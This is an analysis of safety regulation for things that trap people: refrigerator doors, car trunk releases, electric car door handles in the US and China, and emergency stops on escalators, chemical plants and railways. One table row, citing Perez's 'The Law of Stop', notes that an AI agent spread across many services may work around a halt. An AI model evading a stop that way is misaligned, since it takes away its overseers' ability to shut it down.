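The best evidence comes from California. Kraus (1985), in *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children*, used the state's death certificates, and coroners' reports where necessary, to identify children under 15 who suffocated or were strangled between 1960 and 1981. Refrigerators and freezers killed 84 of them in 59 incidents. More than a third of the incidents killed two or three children, presumably because they had been playing together.

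The death rate was high in the early 1960s, fell, rose again in 1966–68, and then declined significantly. Kraus found the same pattern in the number of fatal incidents per million refrigerators and freezers sold. One would expect a delay of about ten years, since a refrigerator built in the 1950s lasted about 15 years.

In 1951 California banned dumping refrigerators where children could reach them, and in 1953 it required people to remove the door or latch first. Kraus could not rule out stricter enforcement of that law, closer supervision by parents, or changes in how children played as other explanations. The numbers are also small and come from one state.

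The age of the refrigerators involved is more persuasive evidence than the trend. Between 1972 and 1981, no entrapment in California involved a refrigerator made after the Act took effect, although most refrigerators in use by then must have been newer ones. An informal survey of a Los Angeles County dump in 1983 also found several of the newer ones, so children could have climbed into one. Kraus still warned against relying too heavily on the standard, because many of the children in the Bureau's study could not exert 15 pounds of force. The doors on sale may have opened more easily than the law required.

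The Act did nothing about the refrigerators that people already owned. After two cousins, aged three and four, suffocated in an abandoned refrigerator in New Jersey, CPSC issued a public warning. By then it had recorded 96 deaths nationally since 1973. Eight children died in 1983 alone, when the newest refrigerators from before the rule were about 25 years old. An old refrigerator was probably most dangerous once its owner had stopped using it and left it in a shed or on a vacant lot. CPSC could only advise people to take off the doors, chain them shut or disable the latch.

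Kraus found a similar problem with baby cribs. A federal standard for slat spacing took effect in 1974, but strangulation deaths in California had not fallen significantly by 1981, perhaps because parents kept using old cribs. He suggested that manufacturers offer a rebate to get the old cribs out of homes.

The Act also did not cover other containers. It applies to cabinets that store food above freezing, so it excludes stand-alone freezers. Another 31 California children died in dryers, washers, ice chests and similar containers over the same 22 years. CPSC credits the makers of various other appliances with later redesigning their products voluntarily, though not all did.

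### Car trunks: from a refusal to a rule

In 1984, William Proehl, a member of the public, petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require trunk releases. NHTSA refused, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Interior Trunk Releases* (1999) restates the reasons. Because trunk lids spring open by themselves, the agency assumed that anyone closing one would be standing behind the car with a full view of the inside. It also knew of no data suggesting that accidental entrapment was likely. It had not considered that a child might climb in while playing and pull the lid down.

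The lack of data on trunk deaths was weak evidence that nobody was dying. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Trunk Entrapment* (2000), a report to Congress, explains that the agency's two main databases cover only crashes on public roads. CPSC's sample of emergency-room injuries does not routinely include those involving motor vehicles, and the FBI's records did not link kidnappings to trunks. None of these sources covered a child who died in a parked car.

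In June 1998 Congress ordered a study of trunk releases. Over three weeks that July and August, eleven children died in three incidents after shutting themselves in trunks. The Centers for Disease Control searched a news archive and found 19 children aged six or under who had died this way since 1987, all from heatstroke, some with suffocation as well. NHTSA's final count was 21 accidental deaths in 11 incidents from 1987 to 1999. Janette Fennell's campaign group, the Trunk Releases Urgently Needed Coalition, had also collected reports of 147 people who died after criminals locked them in trunks.

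NHTSA asked Heather Paul of the National Safe Kids Campaign to convene an expert panel that included carmakers, police, doctors and child psychologists. It met three times in early 1999. One of the psychologists, Lenore Terr, told the panel that small children who are trapped tend to shut down and wait for rescue, much as some had done in the playhouse. General Motors (GM) had a handle that stayed lit for 30 minutes, and found that most children aged three to six could use it. Because GM did not believe any handle would save every child, it also proposed a latch that would not catch unless someone had deliberately set it.

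Ford considered 22 approaches. Its psychologist advised that a child between 18 months and four years old who sees something interesting will grasp it and pull it closer. Ford therefore chose a T-shaped handle that opens the trunk with a one-inch pull, a motion the 1956 ring had not allowed for. The handle needs no power. It glows visibly in the closed trunk after ten seconds of garage light, and for up to eight hours when fully charged. Ford tested whether 27 children aged three to five could recognise the handle and its symbol, and 18 at least partly did. This test was much easier than the Bureau's, since recognising a handle in a bright room is easier than finding it while terrified.

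The panel recommended that NHTSA require a release and leave the design to manufacturers. NHTSA had done this before when it required a second latch on car hoods without specifying its strength. Without a requirement, some carmakers might have done nothing. A detailed performance standard like the one for refrigerators would have taken longer, since NHTSA expected the research, rulemaking and preparation to take four or five years.

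NHTSA published its proposal in December 1999. It estimated that Ford's approach would cost about $2 a car, or $14 million a year for 7 million cars. Because the total was far below $100 million, the agency did not prepare a full cost-benefit analysis. With about 1.6 accidental deaths a year, the cost would be nearly $9 million for each life saved, even if every release worked every time. Preventing some of the criminal deaths would lower that figure, but a witness from the FBI declined to guess whether kidnappers would respond by tying up their victims. Instead of a full analysis, NHTSA relied on the fact that Ford was already fitting the handle to all its 2000 cars, and took this to mean that Ford thought the cost reasonable.

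### A handle or a sensor

NHTSA issued Standard No. 401 on October 20, 2000, and it applied to cars built from September 1, 2001. The panel had wanted January 1, 2001, a date that already included four extra months at the carmakers' request. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2001) reprints the rule, which takes up less than a page. It covers any passenger car whose trunk can be shut with a dummy the size of a three-year-old inside. The manufacturer can choose between two kinds of release:

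- A manual release must have a feature, such as lighting or a glowing material, that makes it easy to see inside the closed trunk.
- An automatic release must detect a person and unlatch the lid within five minutes of its closing.

Five minutes is a sensible limit for preventing heatstroke, because most of the temperature rise in a car left in the sun happens in the first 15 minutes.

The manual option is much looser than the refrigerator standard. It sets no maximum force and does not say which way the handle must move. A glowing handle that no four-year-old could pull would probably comply with the wording. The panel had urged manufacturers to design for the minds and bodies of young children, but NHTSA did not require it. The rule was a quick way to get a release into every car, but it depended on carmakers copying the work that Ford and GM had done voluntarily.

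An automatic release has to work for a child who sits still, while a handle doesn't. GM's automatic system looked for movement together with a difference in temperature, so it could not detect a motionless person, and a rolling basketball could confuse it when the car was moving. GM, other carmakers and their trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, petitioned for changes in two rounds. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Interior Trunk Release* (2002) settled the second.

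| Year decided | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | GM: an automatic release need work only when the car is parked with the key off | Refused |
| 2001 | GM: it need work only if the person keeps moving for three minutes | Refused |
| 2001 | GM: drivers may switch it off temporarily | Refused |
| 2001 | Volkswagen and the Alliance: leave out hatchbacks and station wagons | Granted |
| 2001 | The Alliance: leave out trunks whose lid touches the dummy before latching | Refused |
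| 2001 | Porsche: a front trunk need release only its first latch while the car is moving | Granted at 3 km/h or more, with an extra year to comply |
| 2002 | Porsche: leave out front trunks altogether | Refused |
| 2002 | Ferrari: raise the 3 km/h threshold to 5 km/h | Granted |
| 2002 | Ferrari: three more years for front trunks | Refused |

NHTSA had good reasons for most of its answers. In two of the 1998 incidents, relatives searching for the missing children drove around with them in the trunk, so a release that worked only in a parked car might have failed the children. A driver's convenience didn't justify switching off a safety device. A child may fit in a small trunk that a test dummy doesn't, because a child can bend and a second child can push the lid down. Porsche had the better argument about front trunks, because a hood that flies up at speed blocks the driver's view. Releasing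 only the first latch lets in air and may alert the driver, but a kidnapped person can't climb out until the car slows or stops.

The refusals may still have had a perverse result. NHTSA told GM that it could use a manual handle until automatic systems improved, and acknowledged that an automatic system might do more for a frightened or unconscious child. GM's sensor would have missed children who kept still, but a handle doesn't help them either. The handle was allowed and the sensor was not because the law required only the sensor to work for a passive child. Requiring a handle in every car and allowing an imperfect sensor as well would have avoided the problem. NHTSA mentioned one manufacturer that planned to fit both, so this was feasible.

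Ferrari also pointed out that a carmaker can't put real children in a trunk to test compliance. NHTSA replied that a remote control could operate a manual release, and a 2003 laboratory procedure later set out the official tests. Using a remote control can show that the latch opens, but not whether a child would think to pull the handle.

### Deaths since, and cars already sold

The trunk rule's effect is harder to measure than the refrigerator rule's. At a rate of 11 accidental incidents in 13 years, a three-year period would pass without one about 8% of the time by chance alone. Any decline would also take years to appear, because older cars without a release stayed on the road. Searches of news reports, the source of most of the original figures, can miss deaths. The panel asked for a national data system, and NHTSA requested $200,000 to set one up, but its 2002 notice still relied on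 the same 21 deaths. NHTSA had no reports of accidental entrapment in front trunks, so there was no recorded toll for the rule to reduce in those cars.

For cars already sold, the panel asked manufacturers to develop kits by summer 2000 that owners could get installed at little or no cost. Ford said its handle would fit its cars from the previous five model years. This was a better offer than refrigerator owners had received, but it was voluntary, and owners had to hear about the kit and want it. A recall could have gone further, but it would have required NHTSA to treat the missing handle as a defect in cars that met every rule in force when they were built.

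### How far the industry resisted

Refrigerator makers and carmakers resisted less than the mower makers did. Refrigerator manufacturers had not met Congress's request by the time it passed a law, but their association then paid for the research and supplied the magnetic latch that solved most of the problem. The remaining disagreement was over how many pounds of force the release should require, and an experiment could narrow it. Carmakers accepted the principle of a trunk release, and Ford was installing one before the government proposed to require it. The carmakers' petitions concerned edge cases, extra time and GM's own design.

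By the test set out at the start, the refrigerator rule went at least mildly against industry preference, since Congress had first asked the industry and did not get what it wanted. The trunk rule is a weaker example because, although few carmakers seem to have offered a release before 1998, the two largest American ones were developing their own by the time NHTSA acted.

Being able to count the deaths mattered more than how many there were. Proehl's request in 1984 and the panel's in 1999 were much the same, but by 1999 the agency could cite a list of dead children. For both refrigerators and trunks, the fix was also cheap, and manufacturers made no money from the part that trapped people. Adding an inside release to a trunk doesn't reduce car sales, and a magnetic refrigerator door keeps food just as cold. These cases therefore show more about how to specify a release than about how to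 overcome resistance from a manufacturer that profits from leaving it out.

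## Electrically operated car doors

Many new cars, especially electric ones, have motorized doors that passengers open by pressing a button. If the power fails, the only way out through the door is a separate mechanical release that can be hard to find. People have died in burning cars whose doors nobody could open. Carmakers have more reason to resist a rule than refrigerator makers, who lost nothing by switching to a magnetic latch, because they have sold electric doors as a feature.

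### How the latch fails

In a car door, a hooked catch grips a metal bar on the door frame, and a small lever called a pawl keeps the catch closed. In an older car, the handle pulls a cable or rod that moves the pawl. With an electric latch, the handle is only a switch that signals a computer to run a small motor, which moves the pawl.

The motor normally runs on the car's 12-volt system, which also powers the lights and windows and is separate from the large battery that drives the wheels. The 12-volt system can fail because its battery is flat, or because a crash or fire has cut a cable. The pawl then stays in place and the door stays shut. Makers can't design the latch to release whenever the power fails, because the doors could then fly open in a crash and people could fall out. An electric latch therefore needs a second, mechanical path to the pawl.

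On some Teslas that path is easy to miss. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the agency's review of the 2022 Model 3, describes a lever on each front door, just ahead of the window switches, that opens the door when pulled up. The lever has no label, and the rear doors have no mechanical release. Tesla explains the lever in the owner's manual, but passengers seldom read it. Tesla also cautions owners to use the lever only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary, so they get no practice with it. The Model X has a mechanical release for the rear doors, but its owner's manual tells passengers to remove a speaker grille from the door to reach the cable.

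Other carmakers have similar problems. *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (Huang, 2026) describes a complaint that the inside door release in cars from nine companies is nearly the same colour as the trim around it.

Rescuers can have trouble too, because many of these cars have outside handles that sit flush with the bodywork and pop out electrically, so after a crash there may be nothing to pull. An unconscious driver can't use an inside release and may depend on someone opening the door from outside. According to The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026), Chinese state media reported in October 2025 that the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had died after a crash and fire because passers-by could not open the doors.

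The power can also fail without a crash. In September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of the Tesla Model Y after parents reported, according to Electrek, that children had become trapped in the back seat when the 12-volt system failed.

Huang credits Tesla's Model S with bringing pop-out handles to a wide market, and says that Chinese makers copied them for their streamlined look, lower drag and high-tech appeal. Lower drag lets an electric car travel further on a charge, but it depends on the shape of the outside handle, so a car could have a flush handle outside and an ordinary mechanical one inside. The inside button has to be justified by looks and convenience. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Tesla chief executive Elon Musk insisted on electric doors even after people inside the company raised possible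 safety concerns.

### Counting the deaths

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which a Tesla crashed and caught fire and occupants or rescuers could not open the doors.

The count leaves out other makes of car, crashes without a fire, and injured people who survived. An open door might not have saved all 15, since some may have had fatal injuries from the impact. But in several of the cases Bloomberg examined, people survived a high-speed crash and then died or suffered serious injuries in the fire because they couldn't get out.

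Fifteen deaths is close to the 21 accidental deaths on which NHTSA based its trunk rule, though it is a small number for a company with millions of cars on the road. The count of 21 also came mostly from news reports.

The Chinese figures are harder to use. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* (2026) cites a national crash database showing that accidents caused by door-handle malfunctions rose 47% in 2024 and that hidden handles were responsible for 82% of them. Without the number of accidents, a 47% rise could mean a handful of extra cases. Door handles also rarely cause crashes, so the figures presumably refer to crashes in which a handle failed.

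### Two petitions to NHTSA

NHTSA received two petitions about car doors in November 2025. A Silicon Valley engineer asked for a new safety standard. Kevin Clouse, who owned a 2022 Model 3, asked for an investigation of that model. In July 2026, the agency granted the engineer's petition and denied Clouse's.

After a head-on collision, Clouse's car lost power and caught fire. According to *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026), he could not find the front door release, so he climbed into the back and got out through a rear window. He argued in his petition that the release was neither accessible nor clearly identifiable, and that the car therefore violated Standard No. 206, the federal rule on door locks and latches.

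NHTSA replied that Standard No. 206 has no requirement about where an emergency release must be or how a maker must label it. The standard exists to keep doors shut in a crash so that people don't fall out. It probably never dealt with emergency releases because, for most of its history, the ordinary door handle was the emergency release. As a result, American law requires a release visible in the dark inside a car's trunk, but not beside the seats.

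That answers the claim that the car broke the standard, but a car can meet every standard and still have a safety defect. NHTSA wrote that a concealed release could stop people from leaving a car in a crash or fire. It therefore seems to have refused to investigate mainly because it found only one complaint, from Clouse's own car, among about 179,000 cars.

A single complaint is weak evidence that people can find the lever, because few owners ever need it and those who die because they couldn't use it can't complain. Bloomberg's count is also inconclusive, because it covers all Tesla models and may include few or no deaths in a 2022 Model 3. NHTSA's best argument is the practical one in its *Denial of a petition to open a defect investigation*, which concluded that rulemaking was the better way to address the issue. A rule would cover every new car, whereas Clouse had asked about one model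 year. But NHTSA could also have opened an investigation, and a rule for new cars does nothing for people who already own a Model 3.

The engineer's petition asked NHTSA to "mandate a robust and obvious door egress system in all motor vehicles". Kovac adds that the petitioner wanted manual releases that are "intuitively obvious" and that work when the electrical system fails completely. Granting the petition doesn't commit NHTSA to issuing a rule. The agency told Kovac that it would first gather information and public comments.

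The petition proposed that the rule apply to cars sold from January 1, 2030. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told Bloomberg that he did not expect a final compliance date before 2030 even if the rulemaking moved quickly. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety was more pessimistic, telling Kovac that the rule was not on the 2026 regulatory agenda and that other car-safety rules had taken up to 15 years.

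The trunk rule suggests NHTSA can move faster than that. It applied to new cars a little over three years after Congress ordered the study behind it. At the same pace, a door rule started in July 2026 would take effect in late 2029. However, the trunk rule was very short, and Ford was already installing the handle.

Congress could speed up the process again. Representative Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in 2026 that would require manual door releases in new cars and a way for first responders to get in when the power is out. In May, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced a bill that, according to Kovac, would order NHTSA to require "readily accessible" mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches. Neither chamber had passed it by late July.

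Carmakers could still comply with either bill in name only. The car that Clouse struggled to escape would already satisfy a law that required a manual release on each front door. It might also satisfy one that required the release to be "readily accessible", because the lever was within his reach, although he didn't know where it was.

A test with people would catch this problem. NHTSA could seat adults who had never been in the car, cut the power, dim the lights and count how many opened the door within, say, 30 seconds. This would be much easier to run than the 1956 refrigerator experiment, since adults can consent and ask to stop.

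### China's standard

China has already written a mandatory national standard, GB 48001-2026, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It covers every side door of a car but not the tailgate. Michigan Public's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) describes it as a ban on handles that are exclusively electronic, which is more precise than the "ban on hidden handles" often reported in headlines. A flush handle could presumably stay if it also had a mechanical release and left room for a hand.

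The main requirements, as Gasgoo and the Chinese press report them, are:

- **Outside handle:** Each door needs a mechanical release that opens it without tools after an airbag has deployed or the battery has overheated uncontrollably. The handle must withstand a force of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram object, and still work.
- **Inside handle:** Each door needs at least one mechanical handle that works even if the other means of opening it fail. It must be in plain view, on the door or within 300 millimetres of its edge. A handle on the door must be ahead of the hip position of the person in the adjacent seat, and no more than 680 millimetres above it.
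- **Label:** A permanent, high-contrast symbol of at least 10 by 7 millimetres must mark the inside handle. Any written instructions need characters at least 6 millimetres high.
- **Tests:** If a car has electric latches, its doors must open mechanically both in a test with the power off and after a crash test.

The standard uses both types of rule described earlier. Its measurements and labels are design requirements, and its crash and power-off tests check a result. Together, these rules would fix most of what went wrong for Clouse and require a mechanical release on the rear doors.

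The Chinese standard still has gaps. A symbol of 10 by 7 millimetres is smaller than a thumbnail and would be hard to find in a car filling with smoke. The forces that Gasgoo reports are all minimum strengths, so they ensure that a panicking passenger won't break the handle, but not that a weak passenger can work it. The American refrigerator standard, by contrast, limits how hard a child must push. The Chinese standard also allows a release that needs repeated operation, so someone who pulls once without effect may think the handle is broken. The tests check whether the door opens, not whether someone unfamiliar with the car can work out how to open it.

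China's new door handle standard takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Li Jiaying's *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (2026). Li's bilingual version of the report says that models submitted for approval from that date must meet every requirement except the one for hand space, and from January 1, 2028, they must meet that too. Models already approved have until January 1, 2029, to comply. The required hand space is about 30 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of a matchbox. Makers may have an extra year to provide it because they would need to reshape the outside of the door.

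| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Private petition, November 4, 2025 | Ministry announces the project, May 8, 2025 |
| About 260 days later | NHTSA says it will begin a rulemaking | Ministry's final standard comes out, January 28, 2026 |
| Who writes the rule | NHTSA, after public comments | Ministry, with more than 40 companies and testing institutions |
| First binding date | None yet, and unlikely before 2030 | January 1, 2027 |
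| Check before sale | None, because makers certify their own cars | Authorities approve each model |

China wrote its whole standard in about the time NHTSA took to agree to start work on one. The gap in protection is smaller than this suggests, because already approved models can stay on sale in China with electronic-only handles until the end of 2028, only about a year before the earliest likely American date. For new models, the gap is about three years.

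China's method was faster partly because the industry helped write the rule. Huanqiu's *《汽车车门把手安全技术要求》新国标发布 吉利联合主导起草* (2026) reports that the carmaker Geely led the drafting jointly with a national automotive research centre, and supplied test cars and data. Geely also held six patents on door-handle safety, which it opened to the industry in 2025. This avoided the kind of patent dispute that hurt the American table saw proposal. However, the standard could favour the companies that wrote it, because a company in Geely's position has little reason to ask for a tougher test than its own handles can pass.

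NHTSA's slower process requires it to give reasons and defend them in court, as the mower rule showed. That protects carmakers from a bad rule but leaves buyers with the existing doors while the agency works.

### Cars already on the road

The Chinese standard doesn't apply to cars that people already own, so China used recalls for those. On August 21, 2026, Tesla and eight other makers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles because the inside emergency release was hard to identify or operate. Tesla recalled 2.98 million of them, and Geely, which helped write the standard, recalled about 93,000.

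The remedy for most of these cars is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows after a collision. Some makers will also replace the cover of the release to make it more visible. Electrek (2026) points out that Tesla is not changing the door mechanism. According to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Responds to Recall of Nearly 3 Million Vehicles* (2026), Tesla planned to have free stickers in its stores by the end of September and to carry out the recall over three years.

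Although the lawn mower label achieved little, this label tells passengers where the release is, which many of them don't know. It would probably have helped Clouse, but it can't help anyone in the back of an American 2022 Model 3, which has no release there.

The window update may also help, since Clouse got out through a window. But the windows need power too. The recall concerns crashes that disable the electrical system, so the update works only if the windows come down before the power fails.

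As of August 21, carmakers had not told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in the United States.

### The makers' case

The carmakers' strongest argument is that a car can unlock its doors after a crash without anyone having to find a release. This would help rescuers reach an unconscious driver, much as an automatic trunk release would help a trapped child who sits still. Global China EV's *Draft regulation in China would force EVs to add mechanical door handles* (2025) reports that the draft required doors on the side away from the impact to unlock automatically after a crash.

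Automatic unlocking is a useful addition to a mechanical release but a poor substitute for one. Unlocking a door only allows its handle to work, so if the handle is a switch with no power, the door still won't open. The car also has to wait until the crash is over, so that people don't fall out, and then unlock the doors before the power goes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V862* (2026) covers 120,423 cars that Tesla recalled because their doors could unlock during a crash.

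Accidental opening is also a fair objection to mechanical handles. A large, obvious handle is easier to knock in a rollover, and a child could pull it on the motorway. Huanqiu's *碰撞还能用、断电也能开,强制性国标让车门把手安全不再“隐形”* (2026) lists preventing accidental opening in rollovers among the aims of the Chinese standard, so its drafters thought they could manage that risk. Ordinary cars have long used child locks to stop children opening the doors. However, a child lock that disables the only mechanical handle on a rear door would trap a child in a fire, and a rule would have to specify which danger takes priority.

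Makers can also say that they are fixing the problem themselves. Begeek's *Tesla pousse les autorités américaines à revoir les règles* (2026) reports that Tesla and Rivian, another American maker of electric cars, have begun redesigning their handles and manual releases. These redesigns make it hard to argue that a better release is impractical. They are weaker evidence that makers would have acted without pressure, because they come after the deaths, the Model Y investigation and the Chinese standard. Tesla has to change its doors to keep selling cars in China, and American buyers may benefit if it decides one design for both markets is cheaper.

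Lawsuits could add to the pressure. *Klagen und Millionen-Rückruf* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports that families have sued Tesla in the United States over deaths in cars whose doors would not open. But *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026) explains that the terms buyers accept at purchase keep many safety claims out of court. Owners can opt out by sending a letter within 30 days of signing, though most don't know this. Passengers who never signed the terms are presumably freer to sue, and they are also the least likely to have read the manual.

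## Emergency stops and the safe state

On most powered machines, pressing the red emergency button cuts the power. That protects people only if the machine is harmless without power, and some machines aren't. An electric car door, for example, needs a way to open after the power has gone. The usual rules are precise about the button but much vaguer about the condition in which it leaves the machine.

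### What the button has to do

The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European version, *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), following the standard gives a maker a presumption of conformity with the EU's Machinery Directive, so the authorities start by assuming that the stop is lawful.

The 2015 edition, as iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises it, has these main requirements:

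- A single human action must start the stop. ANSI, the American standards body, lists the permitted controls: a button that a person can hit with the palm, a wire or rope, a bar, a handle, or a foot pedal without a cover.
- The stop must work at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions.
- The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.
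- Each button must cover an appropriate area, such as one section, a whole machine or a group of machines.

The ban on restarting protects whoever is reaching into the machine. A diagram in an older edition, ISO (1996), shows the reset and the restart as separate steps. The 2006 edition allowed a reset only at the place where someone had triggered the stop, presumably so that a colleague at the far end of a production line couldn't clear it while someone was still reaching in.

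An emergency stop takes priority over other controls, but it must not disable anything that frees a trapped person. If a press has closed on someone's hand, a stop that freezes the press keeps the hand trapped, so such a machine also needs a manual release.

The standard excludes hand-held and hand-operated machines, and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The mower's handle bar must stop the blade within three seconds when the operator lets go, without anyone having to decide to stop it, whereas an emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger, knows about the button and presses it.

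IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, covers how a machine stops. In stop category 0, the control removes power immediately. In stop category 1, the machine keeps power until it has come to a controlled halt. iTeh Standards' summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 lists these as the two options for an emergency stop, with the choice based on a risk assessment.

Category 0 suits a machine that halts quickly without its motor, such as a small conveyor belt, or one with a brake that grips when the current fails. Category 1 is better for a heavy spinning drum, which could turn for a long time after losing power, because the motor can slow the drum before the power is cut. However, category 1 requires the controls to keep working for a few more seconds after something has already gone wrong. Both categories end with the power off, so they are safe only if the machine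 is safe without power.

In law, the harder problems lie outside the machine. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop is an institution as much as a device, because someone must have the authority to use it and some ground for doing so. He distinguishes four kinds of interruption:

| Kind | Example | Who can start a stop | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | People don't press the button, or press it for fun |
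| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators, regulators, courts | An abrupt stop can cause the accident |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers, drivers, controllers | A stopped train affects the trains around it |
| Distributed | AI agent acting through many services | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for one part | Halting one part may leave the rest running, and the system may work around the halt |

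### Escalators

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that surveillance video shows about 12 people walking past before someone called emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

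The operator had complied with the rule, because a marked stop button was within reach the whole time. Bystanders' indifference explains only part of what happened. Two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, which suggests they were willing to help but didn't think of the button. Perez also cites a study of security footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

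An unnecessary stop can also cause harm. Most escalators brake with the same force whatever their load, according to *Electrically Based Intelligent Escalator Braking Systems*, so a nearly empty one stops hard and riders fall. The European escalator standard limits deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. At that limit, an escalator moving at half a metre per second would stop in half a second, over about 12 centimetres. *Innovative Technologies That Improve Escalator Passenger Safety* describes the reverse problem on full escalators going down, where the brake can't hold the load during an emergency stop and people pile up at the lower landing.

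A gentler stop would not solve this, because caught clothing could still be pulled into the machinery as the escalator slowed. Washington's transit authority had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts that brought an escalator to rest within 60 inches, so clothing could travel up to 60 inches (1.5 metres) further.

Washington's officials at first kept the escalator stop buttons unpublicised because they worried that pranksters would make riders fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs, as the *Washington Post* reported in 1989. The safety concern was real, but secrecy also suited the operator, which had to deal with every needless stop. It is hard to assign blame for such a stop. When shoppers sued department stores over escalator accidents in Maryland and Washington State, courts refused to infer that the store was at fault,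 because any passer-by could have pressed the button.

Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator. On July 31, 2026, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reports that the rider ahead of her pressed the button and that she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February.

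One rescue can't show that the campaign worked. The July victim had another rider directly in front of her, and news coverage of the February death may have taught people as much as the posters did. In June, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), passers-by in the neighbouring city had also pressed the stop for a trapped person, who came out unhurt. Still, telling people about the button is cheap, and an operator can easily check Washington's fear by counting needless stops and falls before and after a campaign. London relies on the threat of a fine, rather than secrecy, to deter people from activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

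### Chemical plants

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. Simply cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance and build it into an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves. They commonly design it so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. Perez notes that this is industry practice and that the technical standard doesn't require it.

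Letting any passer-by trigger an emergency shutdown would be a bad idea here, and American law assigns the task to "qualified operators". But the person who smells a leak may be a maintenance worker without that authority. Federal law gives that worker only a right to refuse work that he or she reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. California went further for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Any employee at a California refinery may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The recommendation doesn't bind the operator, but it passes the employee's knowledge to someone who can act on it safely.

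Experts can misread warning signs. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room at 2:51 a.m. The staff attributed them to a familiar problem with water collecting in the pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

The automatic layer has its own weakness because it runs on software. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The malware, called Triton, was designed to reprogram the safety controllers.

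An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court for an order. The order must let the company stop "in a safe and orderly manner". European law is stricter and requires member states to prohibit the operation of major-hazard sites whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

### Railways

A train that stops on open track may be safe itself but endanger the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stranded train to walk back along the line and clip small explosive charges to the rail at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of a mile. The next train set them off, and its driver had to stop. The driver also had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Crews now warn the signalman by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the rails so that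 the signals behind them turn to danger.

Passengers' power to stop a train themselves has varied over time. In 1868 British law required railways to give them a way to contact the crew, but not a brake. By 1933 the alarm handle carried instructions to pull it to stop the train and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. On current British trains the alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who can stop immediately or continue to the next platform so that people can get out.

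This is sensible, since it is dangerous to leave a burning train in a tunnel, but passengers can't tell that the alarm has worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, with two of a train's six carriages still in the tunnel, around 100 of some 500 passengers got themselves out. In both cases the alarm worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that anyone had heard it.

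False alarms cause more disruption on a railway than on an escalator. One British operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each. A stop in the wrong place can also start a disorderly evacuation. In September 2026, ABC7 New York's *Passenger in emotional distress sparks chaotic scene aboard Metro-North train* reported that someone had pulled the emergency cord seconds before a train reached its platform at Grand Central Terminal, and passengers climbed out.

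In the worst railway accident Perez describes, a parked train rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. On July 5, 2013, an engineer had left the train, which carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil, on a slope above the town for the night. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air then leaked away, and the train began to roll.

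Switching off the engine was the obvious way to make a burning locomotive safe, but it removed what was holding the train in place. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on securing stationary trains. Canada's transport department, for example, barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while it was attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

### A robot that falls over

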